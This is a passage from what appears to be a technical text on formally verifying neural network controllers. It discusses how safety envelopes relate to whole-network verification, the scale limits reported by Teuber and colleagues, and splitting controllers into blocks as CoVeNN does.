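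A boundary around the network does not make the network smaller. Daggitt and colleagues write that it "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition", and both they and Teuber and colleagues verify their networks whole. Their properties cover large ranges of inputs, which makes them much harder to check than properties of the neighbourhood of one image. Teuber and colleagues regard their 270 ReLUs as close to the limit for such properties, although robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands. One could cut a larger controller into blocks, as CoVeNN does. The envelope would supply the first block's precondition and the last block's postcondition, but the conditions between the blocks would have to come from somewhere else.
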